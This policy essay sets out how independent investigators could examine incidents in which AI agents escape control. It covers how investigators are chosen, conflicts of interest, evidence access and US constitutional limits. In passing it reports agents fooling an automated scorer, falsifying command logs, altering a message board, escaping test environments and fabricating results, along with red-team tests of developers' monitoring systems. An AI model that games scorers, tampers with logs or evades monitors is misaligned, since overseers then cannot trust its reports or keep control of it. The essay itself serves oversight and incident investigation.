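Without a new law, the President could tell an agency to publish an approved list of investigators, but the list would be short. Few organisations can work out why an AI agent escaped, and most of the obvious candidates already work with the developers they would have to investigate. Investigators would have a reason to be lenient if the developer chose from the list, while an official making the choice could favour one company or punish another. The best arrangement is probably to choose at random from the listed bodies that have no serious conflict of interest, while government officials keep the powers to compel evidence and punish refusals.

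### How existing systems work

When hackers steal card numbers from a shop, card brands such as Visa can require the shop to hire a forensic investigator from a single approved list. The PCI Security Standards Council, which the card brands founded, keeps the list. The shop picks a firm and negotiates the fee, but under the council's *PCI Forensic Investigator (PFI) Program Guide* (2021), the investigator determines the scope and sends a preliminary report to the card brands within five business days. A brand can also hire an investigator itself. Shops accept these terms because they need to take cards.

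The independence rules in the PCI Security Standards Council's *Qualification Requirements For PCI Forensic Investigators (PFIs)* (2019) barred a firm from investigating a company whose card security it had assessed in the previous three years, or one that used the firm's other products. The firm also could not accept terms that let the company change or approve the firm's findings, or that kept investigators from staff and material they reasonably needed. OpenAI's agreement for the July inquiry would not have met the PCI programme's standards, because OpenAI decided which events and questions the investigators could cover.

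The PCI Security Standards Council later made its independence rules "more flexible", and most of the programme's changes came from investigators' feedback, according to the council's *Notable Updates Published to the PCI Forensic Investigator (PFI) Program*. Firms now declare their independence case by case and disclose any conflict in each report.

FedRAMP, a US government programme, relies on private firms to check the security of cloud services that agencies want to use. An outside accreditation body examines the firms, and FedRAMP lists those it recognises. The cloud provider picks one and pays it. A firm that helped a provider prepare a system can't assess that system. Under a 2022 statute, assessors must declare any foreign interest in their business every year and report a change of foreign ownership or control within 48 hours. The assessors send their findings to federal officials,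 who decide whether to authorise the service.

Corporate monitors are outside lawyers or compliance specialists who check whether a company is keeping promises it made to settle a criminal case. The Justice Department keeps no standing list of them. In Criminal Division cases, the company usually proposes three candidates and names its favourite. Prosecutors interview the candidates, a committee reviews the prosecutors' recommendation, and the Deputy Attorney General's office gives final approval. Since 2023, the company has had to promise not to hire the monitor or have other ties with them for at least three years after the job ends.

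A May 2025 memorandum from Matthew Galeotti, then head of the Criminal Division, mainly changed when prosecutors impose monitors and how much monitors may cost. In deciding whether to impose one, prosecutors must weigh the benefits against the expense and consider whether a regulator already oversees the company. The latter would favour a monitor for a frontier developer, because no frontier developer has a dedicated regulator. Prosecutors must also cap the monitor's hourly fees, approve a budget, and meet the company and the monitor at least twice a year. But a monitor starts work only after a settlement, which is too late to preserve the evidence of an escape.

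| System | Who lists | Who picks | Who pays | Independence rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Card-breach investigators | PCI Security Standards Council | The breached company, or sometimes a card brand | Whoever hires the firm, usually the company | No inquiry into a company the firm assessed in the past three years (2019 version) |
| Cloud-security assessors | FedRAMP, after outside accreditation | The cloud provider | The cloud provider | No assessment of a system the firm helped prepare |
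| Corporate monitors | Nobody; the company proposes names for each case | The Justice Department | The company | No job or other ties with the company for three years afterwards |

In all three systems, the company under examination normally pays the investigator, so current practice doesn't treat company money alone as disqualifying. Card brands want accurate reports because they lose money when a shop leaks card numbers and are rarely under investigation themselves. AI lacks that advantage. If frontier developers set up a similar council, they would be approving the people who investigate them.

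### Four ways to choose

Letting the developer pick from the list is the quickest method and the least likely to end up in court. It also encourages leniency, because an investigator known for harsh reports may never be hired again. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this problem in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other engineers recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from taking the choice away from the factories.

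Letting an official pick the investigator removes the developer's influence but invites favouritism. In 2007 Chris Christie, then the chief federal prosecutor in New Jersey, steered a monitoring job at the medical device maker Zimmer to a firm run by John Ashcroft, his former boss as Attorney General. Zimmer expected to pay between $28 million and $52 million over 18 months. The Justice Department responded to the outcry in 2008 with its first general rules on choosing monitors. An official could also choose a hostile investigator for an AI company that is in a dispute with the administration, such as Anthropic has had. Investigators who want more government work would have a reason to reach the conclusions officials prefer.

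Employers and unions often choose a labour arbitrator by taking turns striking names from a list of, say, seven until one remains. Neither side can impose its favourite, but the method rewards candidates who have avoided displeasing either side. It also favours the side that knows the candidates better. A developer that has worked with most of the listed bodies would know which team asks awkward questions about monitoring, while an official might know only the bodies' names.

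Under rotation, the next body on the list takes the next case. Nobody can steer a case to a friend, but the body whose turn it is may specialise in biological risks when the incident is a network break-in. A body also gets its turn even if its last report was poor, which can make it complacent. If the order is public, a developer might delay reporting an incident until a more lenient body is next. A random draw prevents developers from timing their reports this way, and officials can limit the draw to bodies with the right skills.

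### An invented example

Suppose the government's list has eight organizations, and a hypothetical developer called Larkfield loses control of an AI agent. The official in charge applies four rules in order.

| Rule | Bodies removed | Bodies left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No testing of Larkfield's models or systems in the past three years | 3 | 5 |
| No funding from Larkfield or its main shareholders | 1 | 4 |
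| No current work inside a direct competitor | 1 | 3 |
| Able to start within ten days | 1 | 2 |

With only two bodies left, most of the selection methods stop working. If Larkfield and the government each strike one name, nobody is left to investigate. If the official picks, either choice is easy to portray as a favour. If another developer has an escape in the same week, the two inquiries may compete for the same two teams.

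A narrower rule would exclude a body only if it had assessed or advised on the controls that failed. Suppose it excludes one of the three bodies that had tested Larkfield's systems. Seven remain, and six of them can start within ten days. Each side can strike two of those six, and a random draw decides between the last two. The chosen body discloses its other ties to Larkfield in its report, and staff with personal ties stay out of the inquiry.

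The narrower rule is probably better, but a body that tests Larkfield's models every year will want to keep that access, even if it had nothing to do with the controls that failed. Banning it from new work for Larkfield for a few years after the investigation would reduce the temptation to go easy on the company, as a similar ban does for corporate monitors. The payment card industry is less strict. It lets an investigator later work for the same company as an assessor, although the PCI Security Standards Council warns that the investigator would then be "highly unlikely" to qualify to investigate that company again.

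### How many qualified investigators exist?

Even the mature payment card industry has few approved investigators. ERMProtect's *PCI PFI Investigations* describes the company as one of about 20 approved firms worldwide. Frontier AI has far fewer specialists who have investigated a model's escape, and METR has done the most prominent work.

METR names at least 25 technical staff on its website, and they had plenty of other work in 2026. METR's *Updates* lists reviews of several of Anthropic's risk reports, tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 before release, and exercises in which staff attacked the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their own agents. An older METR post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, says that METR's willingness to carry out audits depends partly on whether it can hire enough people without neglecting its research. METR could soon struggle to meet that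 condition if every serious incident had to be investigated.

Money is less of a problem. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. It is funded mainly by donations, takes no funding from AI companies, and won't accept gifts from employees of frontier developers or gifts made at their direction. Its founder, Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR was once open to donations from individual lab employees, excluding senior decision-makers, if they made up less than half its funding. Developers still give METR free use of their models, which is worth a great deal to a group that runs large experiments.

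METR knows the developers' systems from earlier work, which is its main qualification and also its main conflict of interest. In early 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, and in September METR began investigating Anthropic's hacking incidents. An investigator who already knows the monitoring systems can find the relevant alert much faster. But if the earlier test had missed a weakness that contributed to a later escape, METR would have to investigate its own work. The same could happen at OpenAI, where staff from METR and Redwood Research tested the monitoring systems in October. A rule like the card industry's three-year bar would exclude METR from inquiries at both companies if it covered this kind of testing.

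An investigator also has to protect the secrets it receives, and METR had two security failures in 2026. In March, attackers stole a credential from a researcher's poorly secured application and used about $600,000 of model access over three weeks. METR's staff didn't notice because they were used to heavy usage and odd error messages. In May, during a wider attack on its systems, METR accidentally left a way into a database. The database was supposed to contain only non-sensitive results, but it also included some data from unreleased or restricted models. METR took the vulnerable service down after a tip about the attackers, then restored it a few days later without spotting the flaw. An independent researcher later reported the flaw.

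METR (2026) believes that nobody reached sensitive information in either incident, and it has since hired a security lead and separated its public applications from its internal systems. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were good at finding this sort of mistake, and an investigator's computers may hold records from several competing developers. Any approved list should therefore require each investigator to have a current outside security review. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes one useful safeguard, which lets researchers see transcripts only from models they have permission to work on.

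Other candidates also have conflicts or gaps. Redwood Research shares people with METR, whose staff list includes Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood scientist who took part in the July inquiry. Listing the two separately would overstate the number of independent choices. The UK AI Security Institute has strong technical staff, but it belongs to a foreign government and funds METR. Commercial security firms know how to reconstruct a break-in, but they may know less about why a model attacked. Some also have ties to AI companies. CrowdStrike worked for OpenAI after the July breach, and Google owns Mandiant, one of the best-known incident response firms.

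Apollo Research, which also tests models, disagrees with METR about payment. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be fairly paid, as assessors are in older industries. Payment would attract more people than donations can, but payment directly from the developer under investigation would create the incentive that Duflo and colleagues found in Gujarat. A common fund would be better, but the President generally can't levy a charge on developers without Congress. An agency could pay from its own budget, or a federal contract could require the supplier to pay whichever investigator the agency selects.

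The White House Accord could shrink the pool of investigators further. If its signatories hire the same few specialists as external auditors, each auditor would have a reason to protect its clients, and a strict conflict rule would bar it from investigating them. The government could reserve some capacity by paying several bodies to stay available. The card industry has let companies keep investigators on standby since at least 2017, provided that the arrangement doesn't compromise the investigators' independence (PCI Security Standards Council, 2017). A government retainer would make investigators available just as quickly, without letting the developer choose a preferred one.

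### Could federally funded research centres do it?

Federally funded research and development centres are nonprofit institutions that work for government sponsors under long-term agreements. In October 2026, Mingyan Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, proposed that the Pentagon designate some of them as outside assessors of the government's standards for evaluating frontier models. She named four:

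- MITRE's National Security Engineering Center;
- the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing;
- MIT Lincoln Laboratory;
- Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute.

Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from developers. They already have secure buildings, technical staff and contracts with the Pentagon. Under the proposal, they would advise, and government agencies would still make the final decision.

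Liu's assessors would check the classified hacking tests under Executive Order 14409, not investigate incidents. Checking a test mostly means working with the agency that wrote it, whereas investigating an escape means questioning a company's engineers, reconstructing what hundreds of agents did and perhaps concluding that a senior manager ignored a warning. The Software Engineering Institute has some relevant experience, since it set up a computer emergency response team after Robert Morris released his program in 1988. But people who can trace human intruders can't necessarily explain a model's behaviour, so the centres would probably need specialists from places like METR.

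The centres' new role would also change which conflicts of interest mattered. They are fairly independent of AI developers but depend on their government sponsors. If a Pentagon-sponsored centre had investigated Anthropic while the Pentagon was calling the company a supply-chain risk, Anthropic would have had good reason to distrust the result. The conflict could be just as serious if the Pentagon used the failed model and wanted to keep it. An investigation wouldn't have to go through the Pentagon, because the Commerce Department already sponsors a cybersecurity research centre run by MITRE.

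Confidentiality would be easier to protect with these centres than with most private investigators, because under federal purchasing rules they are already expected to handle companies' proprietary data and avoid conflicts of interest. Publishing the findings would be harder, because a sponsor normally has a say in what a centre releases. A directive should therefore state in advance that the public will get the findings, except for specific material that an official certifies as dangerous or secret.

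### Who should keep the list?

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, is the obvious candidate to draw up the list. Its staff know the technology and the organisations that work on it. Agencies could use the list in contracts, settlements and their own inquiries. However, the centre has had trouble keeping its work independent of the White House.

In April 2026 the administration hired a director for the centre and dismissed him within days. His successor resigned after a few months. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported that in June, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston replied that many agencies contributed to the President's AI agenda and that Cairncross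 was doing excellent work. On 12 October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cited a report in The Information that three senior officials from the centre would move to the White House. An unnamed White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

On 8 November the Associated Press reported that the White House's involvement went further than the planned move. Two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff, said that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre still had no permanent leader and received $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The White House didn't respond to specific questions about the centre. Its statement instead mentioned continued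 American leadership, the Super Intelligence Force, and a report on risks that the President had commissioned.

Critics told the AP that political control could lead officials to change or suppress findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the President could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could be true, since a better-funded centre might vet investigators more thoroughly, but White House officials who dislike a report could still have the investigator who wrote it removed from the list.

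The centre's voluntary testing agreements with developers are another weak point, because a developer that objects to an addition to the list could threaten to withdraw from testing. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the centre renegotiated the earliest agreements to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and the President's AI plan.

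A presidential directive can't make the agency that keeps the list legally independent of the President, but it can make interference easier to see. The agency could publish the criteria for joining, list investigators for a fixed term, and give written reasons whenever it rejects or removes one. An outside accreditation body could first check each applicant's competence and security, as in FedRAMP. Liu recommends publishing criteria for the "trusted partners" that get early access to models under Executive Order 14409, because otherwise nobody can properly judge who is eligible. The case for publishing criteria is even stronger for investigators, because they may have to criticise the administration's own suppliers.

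### A review board created by order

The President could give the work to a standing board instead of a list of separate organisations. President Biden did this for cybersecurity in May 2021, when he ordered the Department of Homeland Security to set up the Cyber Safety Review Board (Executive Order 14028). The board combined federal officials with experts from private companies. It began work in early 2022 with 15 part-time members, and its deputy chair was a senior security executive at Google.

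The board had no subpoena power, so it asked companies, researchers and governments for information, and most agreed to help. Its first report, in July 2022, covered a flaw in Log4j, free software inside a huge number of other programs. About 80 organisations and individuals contributed, and the board warned that vulnerable copies might remain in use for a decade or longer. A second report, in 2023, explained how Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers that included teenagers, had broken into large companies with simple methods such as tricking phone company staff.

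The third report shows how much a board can achieve when a company cooperates. In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of senior American officials, including the Commerce Secretary. Microsoft cooperated with the review, and the board still concluded in 2024 that the intrusion was preventable and that the company's security culture was "inadequate". The board also established that Microsoft had published an incorrect account of how the hackers probably got the key. Microsoft admitted the error to the board in November 2023 but didn't correct its public statement until March 2024, after repeated questions. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, later told Congress that the company accepted responsibility for every problem in the report.

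A frontier developer might not cooperate as fully as Microsoft did. Microsoft sells a great deal of software to the government, and the victims included cabinet-level officials, so a refusal would have looked terrible. The board also had no power to compel more information when cooperation stopped producing answers, and neither Microsoft nor the board ever determined how the hackers had obtained the key. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security asked Congress to make the board permanent and give it limited subpoena power, but Congress didn't do so.

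The government also controlled what the board examined. Biden's order told it to start with the SolarWinds breach, in which Russian spies entered federal agencies through a corrupted software update. The board examined Log4j instead and never completed a full review of SolarWinds. Some critics wanted full-time members, because people with senior jobs at technology companies were judging their employers' competitors and customers.

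On 20 January 2025, the first day of President Trump's second term, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including this board. The board had recently started investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone companies. Biden had created the board without a vote in Congress, and the new administration didn't need one to stop the inquiry.

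An AI version could avoid some of these problems. The order could define which incidents trigger an investigation, so that officials couldn't skip an embarrassing one, and the board could hire listed investigators instead of relying on busy executives. If a developer refused to provide records, the board could ask the Commerce Department or the FTC to use their existing powers. The Federal Advisory Committee Act would normally require open meetings and a balanced membership for a group of outsiders who advise an agency. Homeland Security has a special statutory power to exempt its committees from the Act, which is a practical reason to house the board there if it will discuss secret models. But none of these measures would stop a President from dismissing the board during an investigation.

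### Can a private investigator hold government power?

The Constitution limits how much public power the government can give to private organisations. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a statute that let large coal producers and miners' representatives set hours and wages for the whole industry, including producers who had objected. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because it gave some businesses power over their competitors. Congress then rewrote the law so that local boards of producers proposed coal prices and a federal commission could approve, change or reject them. The Court upheld that arrangement in 1940.

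The most recent major decision is *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission makes telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidises phone and internet services. A private nonprofit company estimates how much the fund will need, and the commission uses the estimate to set the payments. The Court upheld the system 6–3 because the company only advises the commission, which makes the decisions.

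Courts have had more difficulty with private bodies that investigate and punish. A 2020 statute let a private horseracing authority subpoena records, search premises and penalise people in the sport, under FTC supervision. The Fifth Circuit held in 2024 that the authority's enforcement powers were unconstitutional because the FTC had too little control over them, but other appeals courts disagreed. In June 2025 the Supreme Court set the Fifth Circuit's ruling aside and told it to reconsider the case in light of *Consumers' Research*.

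An investigator that only reports facts therefore carries much less legal risk than one that decides what happens next. If METR wrote that an engineer had dismissed an alert, the report might embarrass the developer but wouldn't change its legal rights. An official would still have to decide whether to act, and the developer could dispute the evidence. If METR could fine the developer, order it to stop testing or block its next release, METR would be exercising government power. The problem would be worse if the investigator also worked for a competitor, because the arrangement would start to resemble the one in *Carter Coal*.

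Demands for evidence fall between these cases. An investigator has to be able to say which logs it needs, but an official should sign any legal demand, hear the company's objections and be free to narrow the demand. The official must exercise independent judgement, because if the Commerce Department signed whatever its investigator drafted, a developer could argue that the private body was really in charge.

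A court will want officials to control the investigator, but if officials can rewrite the conclusions, the inquiry is no longer a third-party investigation. A directive could let officials decide what the company must hand over, while only the investigator decides what the evidence shows.

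## What access could a directive define, and what could a company refuse?

A directive could define access to a company's logs, staff, models and training data, but an agency could enforce only what its statute covers. If the agency had subpoena power, the company would probably have to hand over the logs of a serious incident. The company could insist on a warrant before officials entered its offices, keep its lawyers' advice private, and probably refuse to run or retrain a model for investigators. A company that had agreed to the access in a contract would lose most of these objections.

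### The access METR asked for

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, METR published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. A propensity is what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. METR wanted developers to keep a systematic record of misalignment incidents and reserve deep investigations for the worst. According to The Decoder, METR had already documented 44 cases in a May report in which agents acted against their users' intentions, for instance by escaping a test environment, making up results or covering their tracks.

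METR asked for several kinds of access because each provides different information. Full transcripts show what an agent did, in what order, and how its written reasoning changed. METR would also accept the test environments (the machines and files the agents worked with) so that investigators could reconstruct events. A transcript might show that an agent opened a file about scoring, but investigators may need the environment to learn what the file contained.

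Investigators can run the model to learn whether it would do the same thing again. Anthropic learned this by rerunning Mythos 5 after the attack on a real software project. Investigators can also change one detail at a time, such as the task's difficulty or whether the target looks real, to see whether the model stops or does something worse.

In interviews, staff can explain which safeguards were active, what they expected the test to do and why they restarted it after a warning. An engineer is unlikely to criticise a manager who is present. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR asked developers in October to allow these interviews in private.

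Searches of training data can show where the behaviour came from. METR wants to have a model search the training records for a certain kind of episode, following written instructions. The agents in July were trying to fool an automated scorer, so a search could show how often agents had fooled scorers during training and whether they were rewarded for it.

For a more thorough inquiry, METR suggests ablation, which means retraining a model without some of its training data. If the new model no longer attacks, the missing data probably contributed to the behaviour. Retraining an entire frontier model would be extremely expensive, so investigators would more likely repeat a late stage of training or use a smaller model, which might not behave like the original.

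### The ordinary records around a model

METR's proposal focuses on the model and its training. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) draws on accident investigation in fields such as aviation, where a crash usually has a chain of causes. It divides the causes of an AI incident into three groups. System factors include training and the code around the model, contextual factors include the task and the available tools, and cognitive errors are mistakes in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts.

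The July breach probably had causes in all three groups. Training may have rewarded cheating, although nobody outside OpenAI has been able to check. Many of the tasks were impossible, and agents that should have been isolated could reach one another. The agents also operated on the false assumption that the scorer would read their logs. An investigator who looked only at the model could easily miss the impossible tasks, which OpenAI could fix much faster than it could retrain a model.

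Ezell and colleagues ask for many records that aren't on METR's list, as The Decoder describes it. They want the developer's standing instructions to the model, the version of every tool, error messages and a log of recent changes. They also want the settings that control randomness, because without them a rerun may differ from the original by chance.

Outside investigators may need a company's change log to find the cause of an incident. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made one of its models excessively flattering. OpenAI later wrote that several changes had each looked beneficial but might have caused the problem in combination. An outsider with only the finished model would not have known which changes to test.

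Ezell and colleagues also separate what a company should include in every incident report from what it should keep and provide on request. An ordinary report would include redacted logs and the exact model version. Access to the model itself would depend on how severe the incident was, and investigators could work on the company's premises or through a special connection. This is a sensible structure for a directive, because few of METR's 44 cases would have justified months of work inside a developer.

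### Terms for preserving evidence

A company should start preserving evidence as soon as staff suspect that a model has bypassed its controls, before anyone knows how serious the event is. It would stop automatically deleting relevant logs and keep the exact model weights, settings and surrounding code. If the model were dangerous, the company could encrypt the weights, provided it could still decrypt them for a supervised test.

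If companies must preserve records only once they suspect an incident, they may already have deleted the relevant ones. Ezell and colleagues note that in 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, or up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage rules. Companies may keep their internal test logs for longer, but Anthropic didn't find its January incident until August. A directive could ask companies to keep records for a year from all tests in which agents can run code, and to keep customers' conversations for shorter periods.

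The logs also need protection from the agents. In some of the July transcripts, agents falsified the record of a command, and others had enough control over OpenAI's servers to alter the message board. METR argued in October that developers should treat the tools they use to monitor their agents as security-critical infrastructure. The simplest way to protect the logs is to copy them, as the agents work, to a separate system where no agent can overwrite them.

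### Period, place and people

The directive should tie the period under investigation to the incident. That period could run from the first sign of the fault to the day the company regained control, and investigators could go further back if the evidence pointed to earlier events. OpenAI's dates for the July inquiry left out the earlier message boards and the later takeover of its own servers.

A company can define the right period and still miss records, so investigators should be able to repeat its search themselves. Anthropic relied on an AI agent for the search that missed the January incident. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the same outside partner had built all four of the evaluations that went wrong, so a company should also have to ask its contractors for their records.

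A fair timetable might give the company three days to hand over a first set of logs, ten days to admit investigators and another two weeks to hand over the remaining logs. After investigators asked OpenAI for more records, it assembled nearly all the relevant ones in less than two weeks. A company facing a harder reconstruction could ask for more time, but it would have to explain the delay in writing.

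A company could reasonably require investigators to work on its premises and computers so that records never leave, but this also lets the company watch them. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, in The Indian Express, reports that in autumn 2026 developers were discussing whether their own staff should observe outside evaluators at work. A directive could let the company record which files investigators opened or copied, but bar its staff from sitting in on interviews or reading investigators' notes.

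Investigators should also choose the AI tools they use to read the logs. Commenters on a copy of the July report, posted on the forum LessWrong as *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, asked whether OpenAI would have allowed the team to use a competitor's model, since the team had mostly used a model that took part in the attack. OpenAI would have had good reason not to send its secrets to Anthropic's servers. But investigators could run an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, on a computer in OpenAI's offices.

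Security clearances would be useful only if the evidence included classified material, such as the National Security Agency's hacking tests. Applicants often wait months for a clearance, and courts rarely question a refusal, so officials could keep out a critic by requiring every investigator to have one. A better rule would require some bodies on the approved list to have cleared staff and let everyone else work on the unclassified evidence.

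### Who may redact what?

Suppose a draft report gives the password an agent used to enter a named customer's account at 2:14 am, and says that an engineer had dismissed an alert 20 minutes earlier. The company has good reason to delete the password and the customer's name, but it shouldn't be able to delete the fact that the engineer dismissed the alert, even if that is embarrassing.

A directive could list the kinds of material that may be cut from the published report, such as working attack methods, passwords, personal data and real trade secrets. The company would have ten working days to propose cuts and say which category each falls under. The report would mark every cut and its category, and an official would settle disputes. If the official sided with the company, the investigators could still say they disagreed, as long as they didn't reveal the deleted text.

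Anthropic has already accepted some of this access voluntarily. It announced on 15 October that six METR employees had desks, company computers and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. METR cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. CNA reports that Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and that METR may publicly question a redaction.

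The terms are worse for newcomers. Anthropic is creating three tiers of access, and outsiders in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started in that tier with one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic told Reuters it reserves approval rights while new evaluators learn how its models work and establish a relationship with the company. But an evaluator that needs to win a company's trust before it can publish has a reason to avoid conclusions the company would dislike.

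Two people told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. More than 200 researchers had signed a public letter calling for evaluators to control their own findings.

Readers can judge a report's redactions more easily if an outsider has seen the report with and without them. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of its sabotage risk report, and METR's published *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) discusses both the redactions and the company's argument. An incident investigator could likewise read a developer's unredacted account of what went wrong and publish a review of the account and its redactions.

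### A fast inquiry and a slow one

METR says a full investigation could take weeks or months, and it suggests narrower early inquiries to give the public the basic facts. A directive should formally separate the two. The early inquiry could report within 30 days on which models were involved, what they did, which safeguards were active, who was harmed and whether the danger had ended. Investigators would need transcripts, security alerts and interviews.

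The causal inquiry would examine why the model behaved as it did. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, warns that a harmful action doesn't by itself prove that a model has harmful aims. It adds that researchers who have looked closely at alarming behaviour have mostly found benign explanations. An agent might delete a log to hide something, or because it misread an instruction to free up disk space. To tell the difference, investigators would need to run the model, search its training data and perhaps retrain it.

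The division also suits the law, because agencies can compel records and testimony much more easily than they can make a company run experiments. Under a single order, a company could hold up the whole inquiry by fighting over access to the model, whereas two orders would let the public have the facts while a judge considered that dispute.

### Subpoenas and searches

The Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches, gives companies little protection against a well-drafted demand for records. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the FTC had ordered salt producers to stop fixing prices, and they objected when it required further reports on their compliance. The Supreme Court ruled for the FTC, holding that a demand is valid if the agency has authority over the subject, the demand isn't too indefinite and the information is reasonably relevant. The agency may make the demand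 even out of "nothing more than official curiosity".

A developer could still argue that a demand for "all records about safety" since 2023 is too broad. Officials can avoid that argument by specifying the incident, dates, systems and kinds of records. They can ask for more after reading the first set.

A company can usually refuse physical entry to an inspector who has no warrant. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the owner of an electrical and plumbing business in Idaho turned away a federal workplace safety inspector who didn't have one. The Supreme Court sided with the owner, even though the statute allowed inspections. But it also made the warrant easy to get. An inspector doesn't need evidence of a crime, only specific evidence of a violation or a neutral plan for choosing which businesses to inspect.

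The Supreme Court lets officials inspect a few closely regulated industries without a warrant. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), it counted only four: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and car scrapyards. Hotels didn't qualify, although they needed licences and had to follow many rules. Frontier developers have far fewer rules to follow than hotels, so officials could not safely rely on this exception to inspect a company like OpenAI. Another exception might apply in an emergency, for example if an escaped model were still attacking a hospital.

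*Patel* also governs how officials may punish a refusal. Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest registers to the police on demand, and owners who refused could be jailed for up to six months. The Court struck the rule down because owners had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before being punished. Justice Sonia Sotomayor's majority opinion added that if the police reasonably suspected tampering, they could guard the register until a hearing took place.

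An AI directive could follow the same sequence. The company would have to preserve the logs immediately so that evidence isn't lost during a dispute. It would then have a few days to challenge the demand before facing any penalty, and would keep its right to a hearing.

Outside investigators who accompany officials need a clear job. In *Wilson v. Layne* (1999), the Supreme Court held that police violated the Fourth Amendment by bringing journalists into a private home during the execution of an arrest warrant, because the journalists weren't helping to carry it out. The case concerned a home, where privacy protections are strongest, but a developer would surely cite it. The warrant application should therefore name the outside investigators and explain what they will do, such as identifying which servers hold the transcripts.

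### Trade secrets and the right to keep people out

A frontier developer's training methods may be worth billions of dollars, and companies told evaluators that embedded staff could carry what they learned to rivals. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use, and *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) established that trade secrets can count as such property.

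Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data to get its pesticides approved. The Court held that publishing the data could be a taking if Monsanto had submitted it between 1972 and 1978, when the statute promised confidentiality. Publishing data submitted after Congress changed the law in 1978 was not a taking, because Monsanto knew the agency might disclose it and submitted it anyway in exchange for permission to sell its products.

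Under the decision, the government may owe compensation if officials promise secrecy when they collect the logs and publish them later, so a directive should state from the start what may become public. The decision also means that a developer normally can't get a court to stop a lawful taking if it can sue for payment afterwards. It can still ask a court to block an agency that has no statutory authority.

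The exchange in *Monsanto* doesn't fit AI well. Pesticide makers need federal approval to sell their products, but AI developers generally release models without a licence, so the government isn't giving them anything in return for their secrets. In 2002 a federal appeals court blocked a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish cigarette ingredients, because it found that tobacco companies would lose their secret recipes and get too little in return.

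The best reply to a trade-secret objection is that a secret stays protected when a company shows it to a few people under a duty of confidence. Companies routinely share trade secrets with suppliers and lawyers this way. Publishing a secret would end that protection, but investigators can report most findings about an incident without doing so. For example, they could report that training rewarded agents for fooling the scorer and keep the training recipe confidential.

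Investigators would still have to earn that confidence, particularly after METR's own security failures. METR limits most of its services to approved devices and allows only phishing-resistant sign-in. Developers have also proposed that an evaluator embedded at one company shouldn't work inside another at the same time. That is a fair condition for an incident team, but a ban lasting years would be harder to justify because so few people can do the work.

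*Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) gives a developer a separate argument against having to admit people to its offices. California let union organisers enter farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year, to speak to workers. The Supreme Court held 6–3 that this was a taking because the state had given outsiders a right to enter private land. A standing right for private investigators to work in the offices of every frontier developer would look similar enough to raise the same objection.

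But the Court also listed kinds of entry that don't normally count as takings. They include searches that comply with the Fourth Amendment, and reasonable safety inspections that a business accepts in return for a permit or similar benefit. A short visit after one incident, led by officials with a warrant, should count as such a search. The exception for inspections is less useful because developers don't need a permit.

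### Making a company speak

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), an Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let the state require that disclosure. It said advertisers could be required to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their services if the rule was reasonably related to preventing deception and wasn't unduly burdensome.

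The Court applied *Zauderer* narrowly in *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (2018), usually called *NIFLA*. California had required licensed pregnancy centres that opposed abortion to display a notice about free or low-cost state services, including abortion. The Court held, five to four, that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment. It said *Zauderer* didn't apply because the notice wasn't about the centres' own services and because abortion was a controversial subject.

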